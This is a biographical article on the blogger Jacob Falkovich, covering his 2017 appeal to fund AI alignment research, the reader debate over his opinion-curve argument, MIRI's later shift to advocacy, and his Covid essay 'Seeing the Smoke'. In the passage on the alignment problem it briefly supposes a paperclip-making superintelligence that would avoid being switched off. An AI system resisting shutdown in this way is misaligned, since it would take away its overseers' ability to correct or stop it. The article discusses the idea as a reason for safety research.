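# Jacob Falkovich on AI risk and the rationalist community

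## Jacob Falkovich, his blogs and the communities he wrote for

Jacob Falkovich is an essayist who has written online since 2015 about rationality, dating, money, sport and, occasionally, artificial intelligence. His main blog is Putanumonit ("put a number on it"). As the name suggests, in his early posts he would take a question that most people settle by feel and look for something in it to count. He also posts on Twitter as @yashkaf and on LessWrong, the forum where the rationalist community publishes and discusses essays. He first wrote there as "Jacobian" and later under his own name. At the end of 2024 he started Second Person, a Substack newsletter about dating.

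AI is a small part of this output. The archive of Putanumonit lists two posts under "artificial intelligence", against 29 under "rationality", 25 under "love" and 11 under "sports", though these counts are rough because a post can carry several labels. Three of his essays are relevant to AI risk or to the people who worry about it: a 2017 appeal to fund research on AI alignment (the problem of making AI systems pursue what people intend), the February 2020 Covid warning "Seeing the Smoke", and "Is Rationalist Self-Improvement Real?", a defence of rationality as a trainable skill.

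### A blog from a day job in banking software

In *Jacob Will Work for You*, written for prospective employers, Falkovich (2025) says that he grew up in Israel, earned a degree in mathematics and physics at the Hebrew University in Jerusalem, and then traded interest-rate derivatives for a hedge fund until *Fooled by Randomness* persuaded him that nobody there had an edge over the market. He moved to the United States in 2011 for an MBA at the University of North Carolina. In 2013 he joined Axiom SL in New York, then a firm of about 50 people whose software prepares banks' reports to their regulators. He left in August 2024, by which time Nasdaq owned the business.

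Falkovich started the blog as a way out of that work. In Putanumonit's *HW 01 Cult Writing* (2026), he recalled a client project, eleven years earlier, that was going nowhere and left him nothing to do but read LessWrong all day. He published the first posts in October 2015 and at least one every month through November 2021, 74 months in a row. He then posted in seven months of 2022, five months of 2023 and not at all in 2024.

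Falkovich wrote about many subjects in the years when he blogged steadily. Between October 2018 and March 2019 he endorsed Andrew Yang for president, defended the finance industry and set up a betting game for the Super Bowl. He also drew on his dating history to improve on the textbook solution to the secretary problem, a puzzle about when to stop looking at candidates and accept one. In the blog's *User manual* Falkovich described habits that LessWrong readers would have recognised as their own. He explained that he wrote to learn, offered a small payment to anyone who clearly explained a serious error, and accepted Crocker's Rules, under which a person invites others to criticise without bothering to be polite.

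### The rationalist community and AI

The rationalist community grew up around LessWrong and related blogs, and its members try to reason and act better by studying how thinking goes wrong. *Rat Traps*, a critical essay by Sheon Han, a long-time reader who never joined, traces the community's writing to the comments section of Overcoming Bias, a group blog about cognitive biases. Eliezer Yudkowsky, a prominent contributor to that blog, started LessWrong as an offshoot in 2009. The community's founding texts are his "Sequences", a very long series of essays on subjects including probability, quantum physics and the foundations of ethics. Within a few years, regulars such as Scott Alexander and Katja Grace had started their own blogs, and Putanumonit followed theirs. Libertarians appear to be a minority in the community, though outsiders often take it for a libertarian club. Han cites a 2024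 survey of Alexander's readers, the nearest thing to a census, in which about 20% called themselves libertarian, 35% liberal and 30% social democratic.

Concern about AI is older than the forum. In 2000, Yudkowsky co-founded the nonprofit that became the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), which focuses on the danger of AI that outstrips human intelligence. If the first serious failure of such a system could also be the last, people can't solve the problem by trial and error. They have to reason it out in advance with little feedback, and ordinary biases do the most damage under those conditions. So from its first year, a forum about clear thinking was also a place to discuss existential risk, meaning a danger that could end humanity or permanently ruin its future. Han found the rationalists of the early blogs already "very, very concerned about AI", and recalls that an attentive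 reader could almost watch the formation of the group that later became the AI company Anthropic.

### What Falkovich thought rationality should teach

Falkovich entered the rationalist community by the standard route, but by 2020 he thought that route was wrong for most people. He made the case to the podcaster Spencer Greenberg in a conversation recorded in September 2020 and released the following February (Greenberg (2021), in *Rationality Education and Dating*). He said his own education had been LessWrong and the catalogue of biases that the psychologists Daniel Kahneman and Amos Tversky began. One of these biases is anchoring, in which an arbitrary first number pulls a later estimate toward it.

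His objection was that most human thought serves to fit in with the group and signal loyalty to it. Falkovich argued that it evolved this way because other people, with their alliances, grudges and shifting norms, were the most complicated part of our ancestors' surroundings. People attend to social reality, meaning whatever those around them treat as true or acceptable, which can differ from the physical facts. Someone who thinks this way and is taught a list of biases will spot them in their political enemies. In his account, early LessWrong escaped this problem because it attracted "nerds" who were bad at fitting in and could drop social thinking with little loss. This selection effect would explain why the same lessons worked poorly with other people. Falkovich wanted teaching to begin with the social motives themselves, as Robin Hanson's book *The Elephant in the Brain* does.

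Greenberg, who makes online tools for better decisions, agreed with part of this from experience. Almost nobody took his organisation's early lessons on the sunk cost fallacy (throwing good money after bad) and the planning fallacy (expecting projects to go faster than they do). It did better with a tool for people already facing a big decision, which included a lesson about whichever bias seemed likely to affect that decision. Greenberg also thought that many questions carry no social pressure, so a progressive who feels bound to care about climate change may still be free to think clearly about which remedy works. Falkovich called this naive and gave the example of nuclear power, saying that the emissions figures "slide right off" people who say they care deeply about the climate. Greenberg replied that progressives already know the expected answer on nuclear power, and that it is better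 to choose a question where they don't. Falkovich conceded that this was a good idea.

Neither Greenberg nor Falkovich offered measurements. The closest thing to data in their exchange is Greenberg's failed lessons, which support Falkovich's view that motivation comes before technique. Falkovich's own history is mixed evidence for his theory. He said that Yudkowsky's essay "Politics is the Mind-Killer" was the first thing he read that changed his life, because it made him see that he had been arguing about Israel as an advocate, with no real interest in finding out what was true. The essay is about group loyalty, which fits his view of where teaching should begin. But reading it was enough to change him, even though he was regularly drawn into debates on one side of the conflict at the time, and his theory implies that this should be rare.

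### Post-rationalists, tpot and Second Person

A post-rationalist, or "post-rat", is someone who came through rationalism and now relies more on intuition, practice and social life. Post-rationalists usually complain that explicit reasoning covers less of life than the early LessWrong essays implied, and that some things can only be learned by doing them. They mostly still respect evidence and probability, so there is no clear boundary between the two groups, and people move easily in both directions.

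Many of them talk to one another on Twitter. A loose social scene there, called tpot for "this part of Twitter", overlaps with former rationalists. It has no forum of its own and no founding texts like the Sequences. People belong to it by following and replying to each other, so it is hard to say who is in it or when they joined.

Few documents record Falkovich's own move in this direction, and they do not show a conversion. In February 2019 he announced "Predictable Identities", a weekly series for Ribbonfarm, Venkatesh Rao's blog. Ribbonfarm was partly experimental. Rao recalls in *The Ecstasy of Deep Influence* that he launched it while developing software at Xerox that assembled online texts from fragments of others. Seven years later Falkovich wrote on Putanumonit that he "became a post rat back in 2019" and had joined the "post rat writing cult" at Ribbonfarm, where writing 300 words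 a week on a single subject left him more time to think.

The line is partly a joke, and it only loosely fits what he did after 2019. He published "Seeing the Smoke" on Putanumonit in February 2020 and told Greenberg that about 500 people followed him on Twitter afterwards, so the essay that gained him the most Twitter followers was a rationalist one. That September he was still arguing about what belonged at the heart of rationality, a debate among insiders. In February 2025 his LessWrong profile still described him as the writer of Putanumonit and a helper at the New York LessWrong meetup, though it may have been out of date.

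The change was clearer with Second Person, his weekly newsletter about dating. In January 2025 he announced on Putanumonit that he was now writing elsewhere, and he called the new work "The Dating Sequences", a title that borrows from Yudkowsky. Later that year he put together a selection of the newsletter for LessWrong, *Coupling for Decouplers*, and in its introduction he called Putanumonit "my old rationalist blog". He explained that he had written about dating there for a decade, and that readers had answered with their own stories and questions until he had enough for a book. He started the newsletter after scrapping the book proposal. Second Person thus narrowed his writing to a subject he had already covered for years. Its readership was partly new, since it addressed anyone who dates and kept some posts for paying subscribers.

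*Coupling for Decouplers*, the essay that gives the selection its title, opens with "Rationalism has a dating problem". Falkovich wrote that many rationalists are single, and that their age, the ratio of men to women, and slow-moving lives combined with "fears of an imminent apocalypse" may be enough to explain this. He gave the example of a young man at Lighthaven, the community's venue in Berkeley, who told a woman that her family plans would not work with his "AI timelines", meaning his forecast of how soon AI would upend the world. This comic, passing remark is better evidence of the mood there than of what Falkovich expected from AI.

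His manner had also changed, and some readers disliked it. The essay quotes an email from a follower of the old blog who found the newsletter disappointing and asked "Where are the numbers???" Falkovich answered that writing out a model of dating does little good. Rationalists excel at "decoupling", which means separating a question from its context and from the person asking it. He thought this had served them very well on Covid, where the facts are the same for everyone. But whether a particular woman will go out with a particular man depends on who he is and how he asks, and his actions can change the answer. A commenter on LessWrong objected that this undervalues models, because a person with no prior idea of where to look can repeat the wrong attempts for a decade, while a good model reduces the number of attempts needed. The objection is strong because Falkovich never claimed that attempts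 take little time or effort.

Still, Falkovich made this argument on LessWrong, in the site's own vocabulary, and in the same essay he called himself "a card-carrying honored rationalist veteran". By 2025 he saw AI as the subject the rest of the community wrote about, and he complained that when he and Scott Alexander had written excitedly about a theory of how the brain predicts its surroundings, nearly everyone else ignored it and went off to "just do AI posting".

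### A job at an AI company

In June 2025 Falkovich posted on Putanumonit that he was looking for work, describing himself as a generalist who liked problems that fit no job description. On 27 August he told subscribers of Second Person that he had a new job, that the newsletter would end after one more month, and that a book was taking shape. Three more essays followed in September. On 15 September he added a note to the June post saying that he had found his "dream job", without naming the employer.

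On 26 May 2026, in his first Putanumonit post in nearly a year, Falkovich announced that Thinking Machines Lab, the AI company Mira Murati founded after leaving OpenAI, had hired him as a writer. He presented this as the outcome of the June advertisement, so it is very probably the job he had mentioned in August.

The same post describes a minor conflict with the community that got him started writing. The LessWrong team runs Inkhaven, a residency at which bloggers must publish 500 words every day or leave. Falkovich offered to volunteer there as a blog reviewer. By his account, the only one available, the team replied that it was not interested in working with an employee of an "AI capabilities company". Rationalists use "capabilities" for work that makes AI systems more powerful rather than safer, and many in the community believe it brings the danger closer, whatever an employee's own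 job is. Since every technology company now tries to make some AI better at something, Falkovich asked the team to write down which capabilities it considered dangerous and whether his employer's were especially bad, but he got no answer.

Instead, he began a series on writing and AI capabilities, and had published three posts by 2 June. In the first, he told readers that his employer pays him to have ideas on this subject, and that he would take any good ones to work to see whether the company could train a model to coach people in writing. Since then, he has written about AI as someone with a stake in the industry.

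## His 2017 case for worrying about AI, and what he has said since

On 10 December 2017, years before he worked for an AI company, Falkovich published "AI: a Reason to Worry, and to Donate" on Putanumonit. In it he asked readers to give money to researchers trying to stop AI from wiping out humanity. The post contains very little about AI, because Falkovich thought other people had explained the danger well enough. He linked to some blog posts, a book and a TED talk, and confined himself to "the only thing I know in life: opinion distribution curves". These curves are his picture of how views on a question spread from unworried to worried, and where the informed views fall in that range.

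Falkovich relied on links to explain the danger, which is the alignment problem. An AI far better than people at reaching its goals would be dangerous if those goals left out something people need. Clark Gaebel, one of the readers who gave money, suggested spending 30 quiet seconds trying to design a superintelligence that makes as many paperclips as possible and isn't dangerous. The obvious designs fail, because almost anything can serve as raw material and because a machine that people switch off makes no more paperclips. In 2017 MIRI was working on the theory of how an ideal agent should reason and make decisions. It hoped this would lead to AI whose behaviour people could understand, predict and prove things about.

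### The climate essay

Falkovich had tried out the curve six days earlier in *What if we're right?* (2017), where he asked whether the median American worries too much or too little about climate change and tried to answer without studying the climate. He searched Twitter and found views ranging from "It's a Chinese hoax" to "Humans should just all die". He took these to be the foolish tails of something like a bell curve, since the most visible people online are rarely the most reasonable.

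He placed two groups of intelligent friends nearer the middle. The first group pointed out that American emissions had peaked over a decade before, that more money would not do much to speed up renewable energy, and that 20% of Indians still had no electricity. The second wanted a national carbon tax and more personal effort, because Americans emitted so much per person and the risk of catastrophic heating was still too high.

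He wrote that the two extremes of the climate debate look equally dumb to a non-expert, and the two moderate camps equally sensible. The incentives also seemed to balance, since industrialists have money and a reason to play the danger down, while climate scientists have prestige and a reason to play it up. He concluded that the median view was probably about right and that he should stop trying to push it either way. He compared it to the price of an Apple share, which was then $169.80, with equally competent analysts arguing for $150 and $190. He admitted that a stock market corrects its errors in ways that a political debate doesn't, and that some controversies are lopsided.

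Several readers objected to the curve itself, which Falkovich had sketched without any polling. One commenter said that about a third of Americans flatly denied human-caused warming, while probably less than 1% wanted humanity to die out. That would give the curve a second hump and move its centre. On LessWrong, where a link to *What if we're right?* also appeared, a commenter noted that caring about the topic and wanting more or less action are separate axes, which a single line cannot show. A reader called shakeddown pointed out that too much worry wastes some money, while too little raises the chance of mass extinction. So it could be right to worry more than the median person, even if that person has the facts right.

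Another commenter said there is no reason to expect the truth to lie near the centre of an opinion curve, and quoted an interview in which Yudkowsky discussed AI. Suppose an AI improves itself by an amount δ, which enables it to find a further improvement of k × δ, and so on. If k stays above 1, the gains keep growing, and at k = 1.1 the gain after fifty rounds is about 117 times the first. If k stays below 1, the gains shrink, and at k = 0.5 all the later gains together only equal the first. Which of these happens depends on facts about algorithms, and Yudkowsky's point was that nobody can discover those facts by "psychoanalyzing people". The commenter was objecting to the climate essay, but the objection applies equally to the appeal that followed it.

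### From climate to AI

Falkovich began the appeal by saying that most of these objections had disappointed him. He then cited CNBC, which had put the cost of fighting climate change in the United States at 2–4% of GDP. He wrote that this might be worth every penny, but that at that level the next billion dollars would probably achieve less. By comparison, AI, which he thought had "a decent chance of wiping out humanity", got 0.00001% of world GDP, which he reckoned was 3% of what Americans spend on Halloween costumes for their pets. World GDP was then around $80 trillion, so that share comes to about $8 million.

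Falkovich argued that the smarter opinions on climate lie closer to the middle of the curve than to the extremes, so the public is about where it should be. On AI they lie at the worried end, far from the typical person, who in 2017 had not heard of the subject. He concluded that humanity should become "a hell of a lot more worried about AI". He cited Elon Musk, Bill Gates, Stephen Hawking and computer scientists from Alan Turing to Stuart Russell as evidence of where the smart opinions were, and said they had become much more worried as soon as they gave the subject serious thought.

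This evidence is weak, because a list of people who thought about AI and became worried leaves out those who thought about it and didn't. Turing, who died in 1954, is also an odd example of a trend. Falkovich also didn't ask who gains from exaggerating the danger and who gains from dismissing it, though he had asked this about climate. In 2017, a nonprofit raising money to prevent an AI catastrophe had a motive to stress the danger, and a company selling AI had a motive to play it down.

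One commenter complained of "whiplash" between the two essays and showed how easily the method could give the other answer. The commenter drew a symmetrical curve for AI, with "over imaginative nerds" who like the Terminator films too much at one end and people who want AI stopped forever at the other. The curve placed reasonable people in the middle, who wanted safety research without delaying a technology that was already saving lives. The commenter argued that foolish and intelligent views exist at every position on every question, so anyone can choose examples that make any position look wise.

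Falkovich replied by asking where "the thousands of crazy geeks" were who wanted to lock up all computer scientists just in case. He said he would start to worry that the pendulum had swung too far if anyone could show him a position at the worried end that was both popular and easy to refute. The commenter answered that a ban on all AI deserved at least as much weight as "die, humans" had received in the climate essay, and that many people who knew more about AI than either of them were less alarmed.

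In the same reply, Falkovich said that thinking people do not simply follow consensus. They can learn about an issue and "establish a baseline of sanity before looking to see where popular opinion lies". This answers the charge of cherry-picking, but it makes the curve much less important to his argument. In the climate essay, the curve was his evidence. He was no expert, so he inferred the right amount of worry from the way opinions were spread. Someone who has already judged the issue does not need that inference, and the curve shows only how far everyone else has to move. The case for worrying about AI then rests on the material he linked to.

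Another reader, evidently the same shakeddown, argued that expertise skews climate opinion too. The reader said the worried side has a "hippy movement" full of non-experts, but that excluding them, the people who know most are clearly more worried than the public. If the AI argument is sound, this pattern also supports worrying about climate, which contradicts the earlier essay. Falkovich answered the reader's other points and agreed on a carbon tax that would cover the full harm of emissions, but he did not respond to this one.

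### Why give early, and to whom

Falkovich gave two reasons to fund research on AI's dangers immediately. He expected people to go on thinking that superintelligence was decades away until the last year or two before it arrived, when it would be "quite late". He also thought that money cannot replace time, because each scientific result builds on earlier ones. A problem that takes 50 years usually can't be solved in five with ten times the annual budget. If both claims hold, research that donors fund only after seeing clear signs of danger will not finish in time.

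His third reason applied only to Americans. The new tax plan raised the standard deduction to $12,000 for a single person and $24,000 for a couple, so after 2017 many people would get no tax benefit from their first several thousand dollars of giving.

Falkovich preferred a collective solution, such as a government-funded "AI safety Manhattan project", and saw private donations as a stopgap. He was "reasonably certain" that MIRI did important work but less sure that it was the best in the field. He suggested five alternatives, including the Future of Humanity Institute at Oxford and the Center for Human-Compatible AI. He promised to match his readers' gifts to any legitimate organisation working on existential risk by giving up to 0.3 bitcoin, then worth $5,150, to MIRI.

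Zvi Mowshowitz, another rationalist blogger, was much surer. He gave MIRI $10,000 that winter and published a post vouching for it as the best place he knew to donate, "by a wide margin". He relied partly on private information, and he disclosed that he had friends at MIRI and had met his wife through the rationalist community. He refused matching funds because he wanted the gift to signal his own judgement without distorting anyone else's. He claimed that a superintelligent AI would destroy everything of value by default, and for support he referred readers to Falkovich's post, which linked to arguments elsewhere.

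Falkovich's readers gave over $35,000, and he added more than $5,000. Nearly all of the readers' total came from three donors: James Landis gave one bitcoin (about $17,000 at the price Falkovich quoted), Gaebel $12,000 and Kevin Fischer $5,000. Fischer had never donated to the field before and said the article had convinced him. Gaebel had worried about unfriendly AI for years, and Landis mostly praised bitcoin as a tax-efficient way to give. So the appeal probably caused some of this giving, but not all of it.

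### The $500 comparison

The commenter who complained of whiplash could afford to give less than $500 a year and doubted that it would make any difference to AI safety. Falkovich replied that if the field spent $10 million a year, $500 would be 1/20,000 of its budget, but only about a billionth of the economic effort going into climate change, which he put at 2% of GDP. The first share is 50,000 times larger, so he asked whether the commenter was really 50,000 times more effective when spending on climate.

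The $10 million AI budget is money for research, while the climate figure comes from an estimate of what dealing with climate change would cost the whole American economy. Even if the budgets were comparable, the ratio would only show that $500 is a larger share of the AI budget than of the climate budget, not how much good the money does. To show that, Falkovich needs a premise about returns, for example that doubling the AI budget would do as much good as doubling the climate budget. On that premise, a dollar for AI does about 50,000 times as much good as a dollar for climate. If doubling the climate budget instead did 50,000 times as much good as doubling the AI budget, a dollar would do about the same good in either.

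Shakeddown had supplied figures that do measure good per dollar, with the best climate charities averting a ton of carbon for $0.81 and each ton causing about $31 of harm. At those rates, $500 averts about 617 tons and prevents roughly $19,000 of harm. For $500 of AI research to do as much good, the whole field's work for a year would have to be worth about $380 million.

That is a low bar if human extinction is at stake. If each of the 7.5 billion people then alive is valued at only $1 million, a year of research would pass the test by lowering the chance of extinction by one in 20 million. Falkovich's conclusion can therefore hold without his ratio, as long as the research lowers the risk by at least that much and $500 buys research of average effectiveness. Nobody in the debate gave evidence for either condition, and a change in risk that small is impossible to measure. Research could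 even raise the risk. A commenter on Mowshowitz's post feared that OpenAI did this by sharing work that was closer to building AI than to making it safe.

The whiplash commenter also complained that Falkovich had compared AI only with climate. The commenter would rather have paid for clean water or cash for the global poor, causes Falkovich had himself recommended. The commenter also objected that Falkovich dismissed efficient light bulbs because one household's bulbs change nothing, yet asked for $500 because small gifts add up. The complaint about light bulbs is fair, but if a donor's money does more good in AI than in climate, that is true even of a small gift.

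### MIRI and the argument since 2017

MIRI's main work is no longer what Falkovich's readers donated to support. MIRI (2025) said in a fundraising appeal that its main focus from 2000 to about 2022 had been technical research, and that it had since "pivoted to raising an alarm" about the race to superintelligence. It kept only a small amount of technical alignment work in-house. Its 2026 budget set aside $3.2 million for outreach and $2.3 million for research, which included most of its governance work.

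This weakens Falkovich's second reason for giving early. Slow, cumulative science needs an early start, but MIRI now doubts that there is time for the science and wants governments to halt the race. But Falkovich had also told his readers that it was important to spread the word, and MIRI now spends most of its effort trying to do that. Its leaders' book *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies* reached number seven on the *New York Times* nonfiction list, and their interviews drew millions of views. MIRI also reported that mainstream coverage of the AI industry now routinely mentions rogue superintelligence. MIRI has an interest in saying so, and people can watch an interview without coming away worried. Still, awareness seems to have grown since 2017, when Falkovich could write that the median person did not know the topic existed.

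His other reason, that people would think superintelligence was decades away until a year or two before it arrived, looks doubtful. By late 2025 the leading AI companies were, in MIRI's words, "explicitly rushing to create superintelligence". If it arrives after 2027, at least some warning will have come earlier than Falkovich expected.

The worried end of the curve has also changed since 2017, when Falkovich could ask where the people who wanted to stop AI research were. MIRI has since published a draft international agreement to stop the development of superintelligence. This is well short of locking up computer scientists, and it is not the popular and easily refuted position he asked to see. People as different as the AI researcher Yoshua Bengio, the economist Ben Bernanke and the political strategist Steve Bannon endorsed the book, though reviewers were sharply divided. The curve doesn't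 show whether MIRI has gone too far, because that depends on whether MIRI is right about AI.

Funding has grown less than attention. MIRI expected to spend about $7.1 million in 2025, roughly 70% of what Falkovich had assumed for the whole field in 2017. Its annual spending had stayed between $5.4 million and $7.7 million since 2019. Its 2025 fundraiser, the first in six years, aimed to raise $6 million. It raised just over $1.8 million and secured a matching grant of $1.6 million, so small donors could still make a noticeable difference there.

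### Later remarks on AI

Falkovich has written little about the danger since. His next substantial remarks on artificial minds are about what they might feel. They appear near the end of *The Real Problem* (2023), his review of *Being You* by the neuroscientist Anil Seth. Seth's theory is that perception is the brain's best guess about what causes its own signals. The redness of a strawberry, for example, is part of the brain's model of how surfaces behave under changing light.

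The brain builds such models to keep the body alive. Falkovich explained this with a theorem by Roger Conant and William Ashby, which holds that anything that controls a system well must have, or be, a model of that system. A thermostat with the weather forecast and the properties of the room will control the temperature better than one with only a thermometer. A living body must keep its temperature, blood sugar and oxygen within narrow limits, so the brain needs a rich model of the body and of what its own actions will do. On this account, the most vivid experiences, such as pain and mood, are primarily about the body and secondarily about the outside world.

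Falkovich used this against the economist Robin Hanson, who has described a future full of "ems", digital emulations of human brains. In Falkovich's example, an emulated Elon Musk would have the same sense of self as the original and enjoy virtual feasts. Falkovich doubted that this was possible, even in principle. With no body to keep alive, and with different senses and possible actions, a digital mind would model its world in an entirely alien way. Its experience, if it had any, would be just as alien, and Falkovich found it easier to imagine being a bat than being such a mind.

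The argument works better against a mind built from scratch than against a brain emulation. An emulation copies a particular brain, including its model of a body, and its makers could simulate hunger and a heartbeat for it. Falkovich would have to explain why a simulated body is not enough.

He also wrote that consciousness has a lot to do with living and little to do with intelligence, and that people should therefore ascribe it more readily to animals. By the same logic, a machine's intelligence would be poor evidence that it feels anything. This is compatible with his 2017 warning, since the paperclip maker would be dangerous even if it felt nothing. Falkovich's examples of systems that appear to have a purpose include a guided missile, which can hit its target without feeling anything.

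In his 2026 posts on writing, Falkovich treated AI mainly as a possible coach for writers. That November, in *Thinking is Hard (for Humans)*, he defined thinking as controlling one's thoughts "in a directed, motivated way to achieve a goal" (Falkovich, 2026) and complained that people now use the word for anxious rumination. The definition does not require a body, so a machine might meet it without being conscious in Seth's sense, but Falkovich introduced it to criticise how people think.

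Falkovich does not appear to have published an estimate of how likely AI is to cause a catastrophe, or any policy proposal since the "Manhattan project" he proposed in 2017.

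## The Covid warning "Seeing the Smoke" and its use as a lesson about larger risks

Falkovich's essay *Seeing the Smoke* (Falkovich, 2020), which won him more attention than any other, is about Covid and does not mention AI. On 27 February, he told his blog's readers that Covid could ruin their travel plans, make them ill or kill an elderly relative. But he wrote that the worst thing that could happen was to be "seen doing something about the coronavirus before you're given permission to".

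He then gave readers permission to read up on the symptoms, buy food, soap and medicine, and decide in advance what would make them stay at home. Anyone waiting for a cue from other people could take it from him, since he had now staked his reputation on being a "coronaprepper". He spent the rest of the essay explaining why people needed a cue.

### The smoke-filled room

The title refers to an experiment that the psychologists Latané and Darley (1968) reported in *Group Inhibition of Bystander Intervention in Emergencies*. They asked participants to complete a questionnaire, either alone or in groups of three, then let white smoke in through a wall vent and watched through a one-way mirror. According to a psychology textbook from CNM, a community college in New Mexico, people who were alone noticed the smoke in about five seconds, and 75% of them reported it within four minutes. In the groups,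 more than 20 seconds passed on average before anyone noticed. Only 12% of the groups reported the smoke within four minutes, and only three of the eight ever did.

In another version, one participant sat with two actors who ignored the smoke. *Bystander Apathy*, an older LessWrong post by Yudkowsky, gives the reporting rate for this version as 10%. It is the closest version to Falkovich's account, in which almost everyone stays put if two companions seem unworried.

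If three people each had an independent 75% chance of reporting the smoke, at least one would do so in about 98% of groups, but the actual figure was 38%. The sample was only eight groups, but the textbook also describes a 2011 meta-analysis of over 105 studies and 7,500 participants, which confirmed that people help more when fewer others are present. The difference was smaller when the emergency was unmistakable.

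### Lily pads and flu

Falkovich's second premise was that an epidemic gives people little to see until it is nearly too late. He borrowed a puzzle from a psychological test of whether people can override a tempting wrong answer. A patch of lily pads doubles in size every day and covers a lake on day 48, and the question is when it covered half the lake. The answer is day 47, because one more doubling fills the lake, but many people say day 24. On day 44, the patch covers only a sixteenth of the lake. Someone who saw it that day and assumed it had been growing by the same amount each day would expect it to take another 660 days to fill the lake, when it actually takes four.

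By Falkovich's figures, Covid cases outside China were doubling every five days, which multiplies them by 64 in a month. He was scathing about journalists who reassured readers by quoting flu's yearly death toll, even though Covid killed 2% of the people it infected and flu killed 0.1%. One reader thought 2% was too high, because only 6 of the 706 people infected on the cruise ship Diamond Princess had died. But that is still 0.85%, more than eight times the rate for flu.

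Another reader correctly worked out that a five-day doubling time means each infected person infects about one other in five days, but wrongly concluded, "It's not very transmissible." At that rate, the number of infections would grow about 4,000-fold in two months.

Many people could do this calculation but kept quiet. Falkovich thought they did so because the wish not to look weird outweighs most other incentives. In his account, journalists would rather miss the story of the decade, and traders billions in profit, than seem alarmist. Worrying about the virus was socially eccentric even as the virus kept spreading. Other people's calm is therefore poor evidence of safety, since they may be calm because everyone else is.

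### What Falkovich did in February 2020

He supported this with a timeline. The virus had spread beyond China by 13 January. By 2 February China had 17,000 cases and the World Health Organization had declared a global emergency, yet share prices reached a record high. Some rationalists began to stock up and cancel large gatherings, and on 13 February Vox mocked people in Silicon Valley for worrying.

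On 17 February, Yudkowsky asked on Twitter how markets should react to an obvious looming pandemic. Most people who answered thought prices should be falling, but most decided to trust the market anyway. Falkovich believed in efficient markets and had not made an active trade in ten years. He stared at the tweet for a long time, then sold 10% of his shares and started buying respirators and beans.

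His other preparations were modest. He stored a month's necessities so that he could work from home and put off booking flights for an April trip. A month's dry food and disinfectant wipes cost about $100. He could have waited two months to write, when the size of the American outbreak was clear, but he wanted to commit himself first: "I'm submitting my answer for reality to grade."

The answers to Yudkowsky's question don't quite fit Falkovich's explanation. Nobody sees what small investors do with their savings, so those who thought the market was wrong and followed it anyway were probably not afraid of looking odd. More likely, they thought other investors knew something they didn't. The CNM textbook explains the smoke experiment in a similar way. Each person takes the others' calm as information, without realising that the others are doing the same, which psychologists call pluralistic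 ignorance. One of Falkovich's readers recalled making the same kind of assumption, that if the markets weren't worried, there was no need to be. Permission helps people who are embarrassed, but people who defer to the crowd need a reason to think it is uninformed, so the lily pads were probably more useful to them.

### A reader in Downing Street

Falkovich wrote the essay in four hours, and about 20,000 people read it in its first week. He calculated that if 1% of them avoided catching the virus and passing it on, the essay had probably saved several lives. The 1% is a guess, but some readers described acting on the essay. One in Australia filled the freezer, took a child out of school before the schools closed and told the grandparents to stay away from people.

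Dominic Cummings, chief adviser to the British prime minister, Boris Johnson, until late 2020, also read the post. On 20 March 2021 he thanked Falkovich on Twitter for his "Seeing Smoke blog", writing that it and "ScottA on 2 March" had helped him and some others in Downing Street "realize we were going terribly wrong". Falkovich responded two weeks later with an essay, *Monastery and Throne* (2021), which Daniel Speyer adapted as a speech for the Secular Solstice, a rationalist winter ceremony. Falkovich and Speyer quote the tweet in the speech and identify "ScottA" as Scott Alexander.

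Cummings did not say in the tweet what he and the others then did, or when. On 3 March the government published a plan to trace and isolate known cases, while acknowledging that widespread exposure might be inevitable. According to Falkovich, Cummings was pushing hard for a shutdown around 12 March, when scientific advisers warned of 500,000 deaths if the virus spread unchecked. The national lockdown followed on 23 March.

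Cummings has also given other explanations for the government's slowness. He told MPs, in evidence published by the UK Parliament, that the Western world "completely failed to see the smoke" in January. He said he had raised pandemic planning with the prime minister's office around 25 January, a month before Falkovich's essay. He partly blamed bad data. According to *PM's former adviser blames science assumptions and lack of data*, in Research Professional News, he complained that official graphs put the peak 12 weeks away, so everyone thought they had until June.

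Sceptics have questioned how much the blogs mattered. In the comments on Yarrow's *Did LessWrong call covid-19 early?*, a post on the Effective Altruism forum, one participant asked why 229 scientists still had to call for tougher measures in mid-March if bloggers had changed minds in Downing Street two weeks earlier. Another pointed out that Kim Kardashian persuaded Donald Trump to pardon a prisoner because she had access to him, which is no evidence that she is a first-rate thinker about criminal justice. Cummings happened to read rationalist blogs but probably not the online forum for preppers, whose members could have been just as early and got no credit. The essay may well have helped him distrust the calm around him, but his tweet is the only direct evidence for this, and he wrote it a year later.

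### "Monastery and Throne"

When Falkovich saw the tweet, he thought "holy shit!" and then that he would have written a better post had he known Cummings would read it. He then decided that more research would not have improved it. In late February he knew of no better policy than to shut everything down, including travel, and take time to think. By mid-March he favoured short, very early lockdowns and equally quick reopenings, but Britain already had ten times as many cases per head as New Zealand, where he thought this approach had worked. A year later he was still not confident that the British lockdown had been a good idea.

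His later Covid writing went less well. He spent much of March reading about the drug hydroxychloroquine, which turned out to be mostly a waste of time. In December he predicted a relatively high chance of a large spring wave of infections, but he underestimated the vaccines.

From this he argued that rationalists should not seek power. In his view, people look to institutions such as the New York Times and the US Centers for Disease Control and Prevention (CDC) to learn what their peers accept, and care less about whether it is true. The main job of those in charge is therefore to coordinate social reality, and being right is a different skill. He took this last point from Zvi Mowshowitz. A truth-seeker who gains power will be tempted to choose statements for their effect on the public. Falkovich called this habit "nudgerism" in officials, who had, for instance, discouraged masks because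 they might create "a false sense of security". He despised it but doubted that he would do any better himself.

Falkovich preferred to stay in what he called the monastery, borrowing the metaphor from the writer Byrne Hobart, who had compared rationalists to monks who contemplate the world and pass down what they notice. In Mowshowitz's account of how such ideas spread, a few people produce them, a larger group can tell the good ones from the bad, a third group turns them into something the public recognises, and only then do the authorities act. Cummings had skipped these stages by reading the blogs himself, and Falkovich "just happened to be the monk that was on duty that day". He recommended that anyone in power who wanted a rationalist adviser hire one in secret and pay only for accurate predictions.

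The argument relies on a sharp contrast between rationalists and everyone else. Falkovich guessed, with no data, that he spent 97% of his time in social reality and that a typical person spent 99.9%. A LessWrong commenter objected that truckers, builders and small business owners deal with physical reality all the time. A builder can tell when a new construction rule makes no sense and still accept a doubtful statement from the CDC. The objection seems closer to the truth, and it suggests that rationalists also follow the crowd on some subjects.

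Falkovich also wrote that he tries to make his readers more independent of social reality. "Seeing the Smoke" instead used his reputation to let them worry without embarrassment. Raemon, who chose it for LessWrong's curated list, wrote that its main takeaway was "social permission to worry". In June, when Falkovich calculated that it was safe to meet small groups of friends, the people who had praised him in February called him irresponsible. He concluded that they had needed permission to start worrying and did not want permission to stop, so by his own account the essay had not made them more independent.

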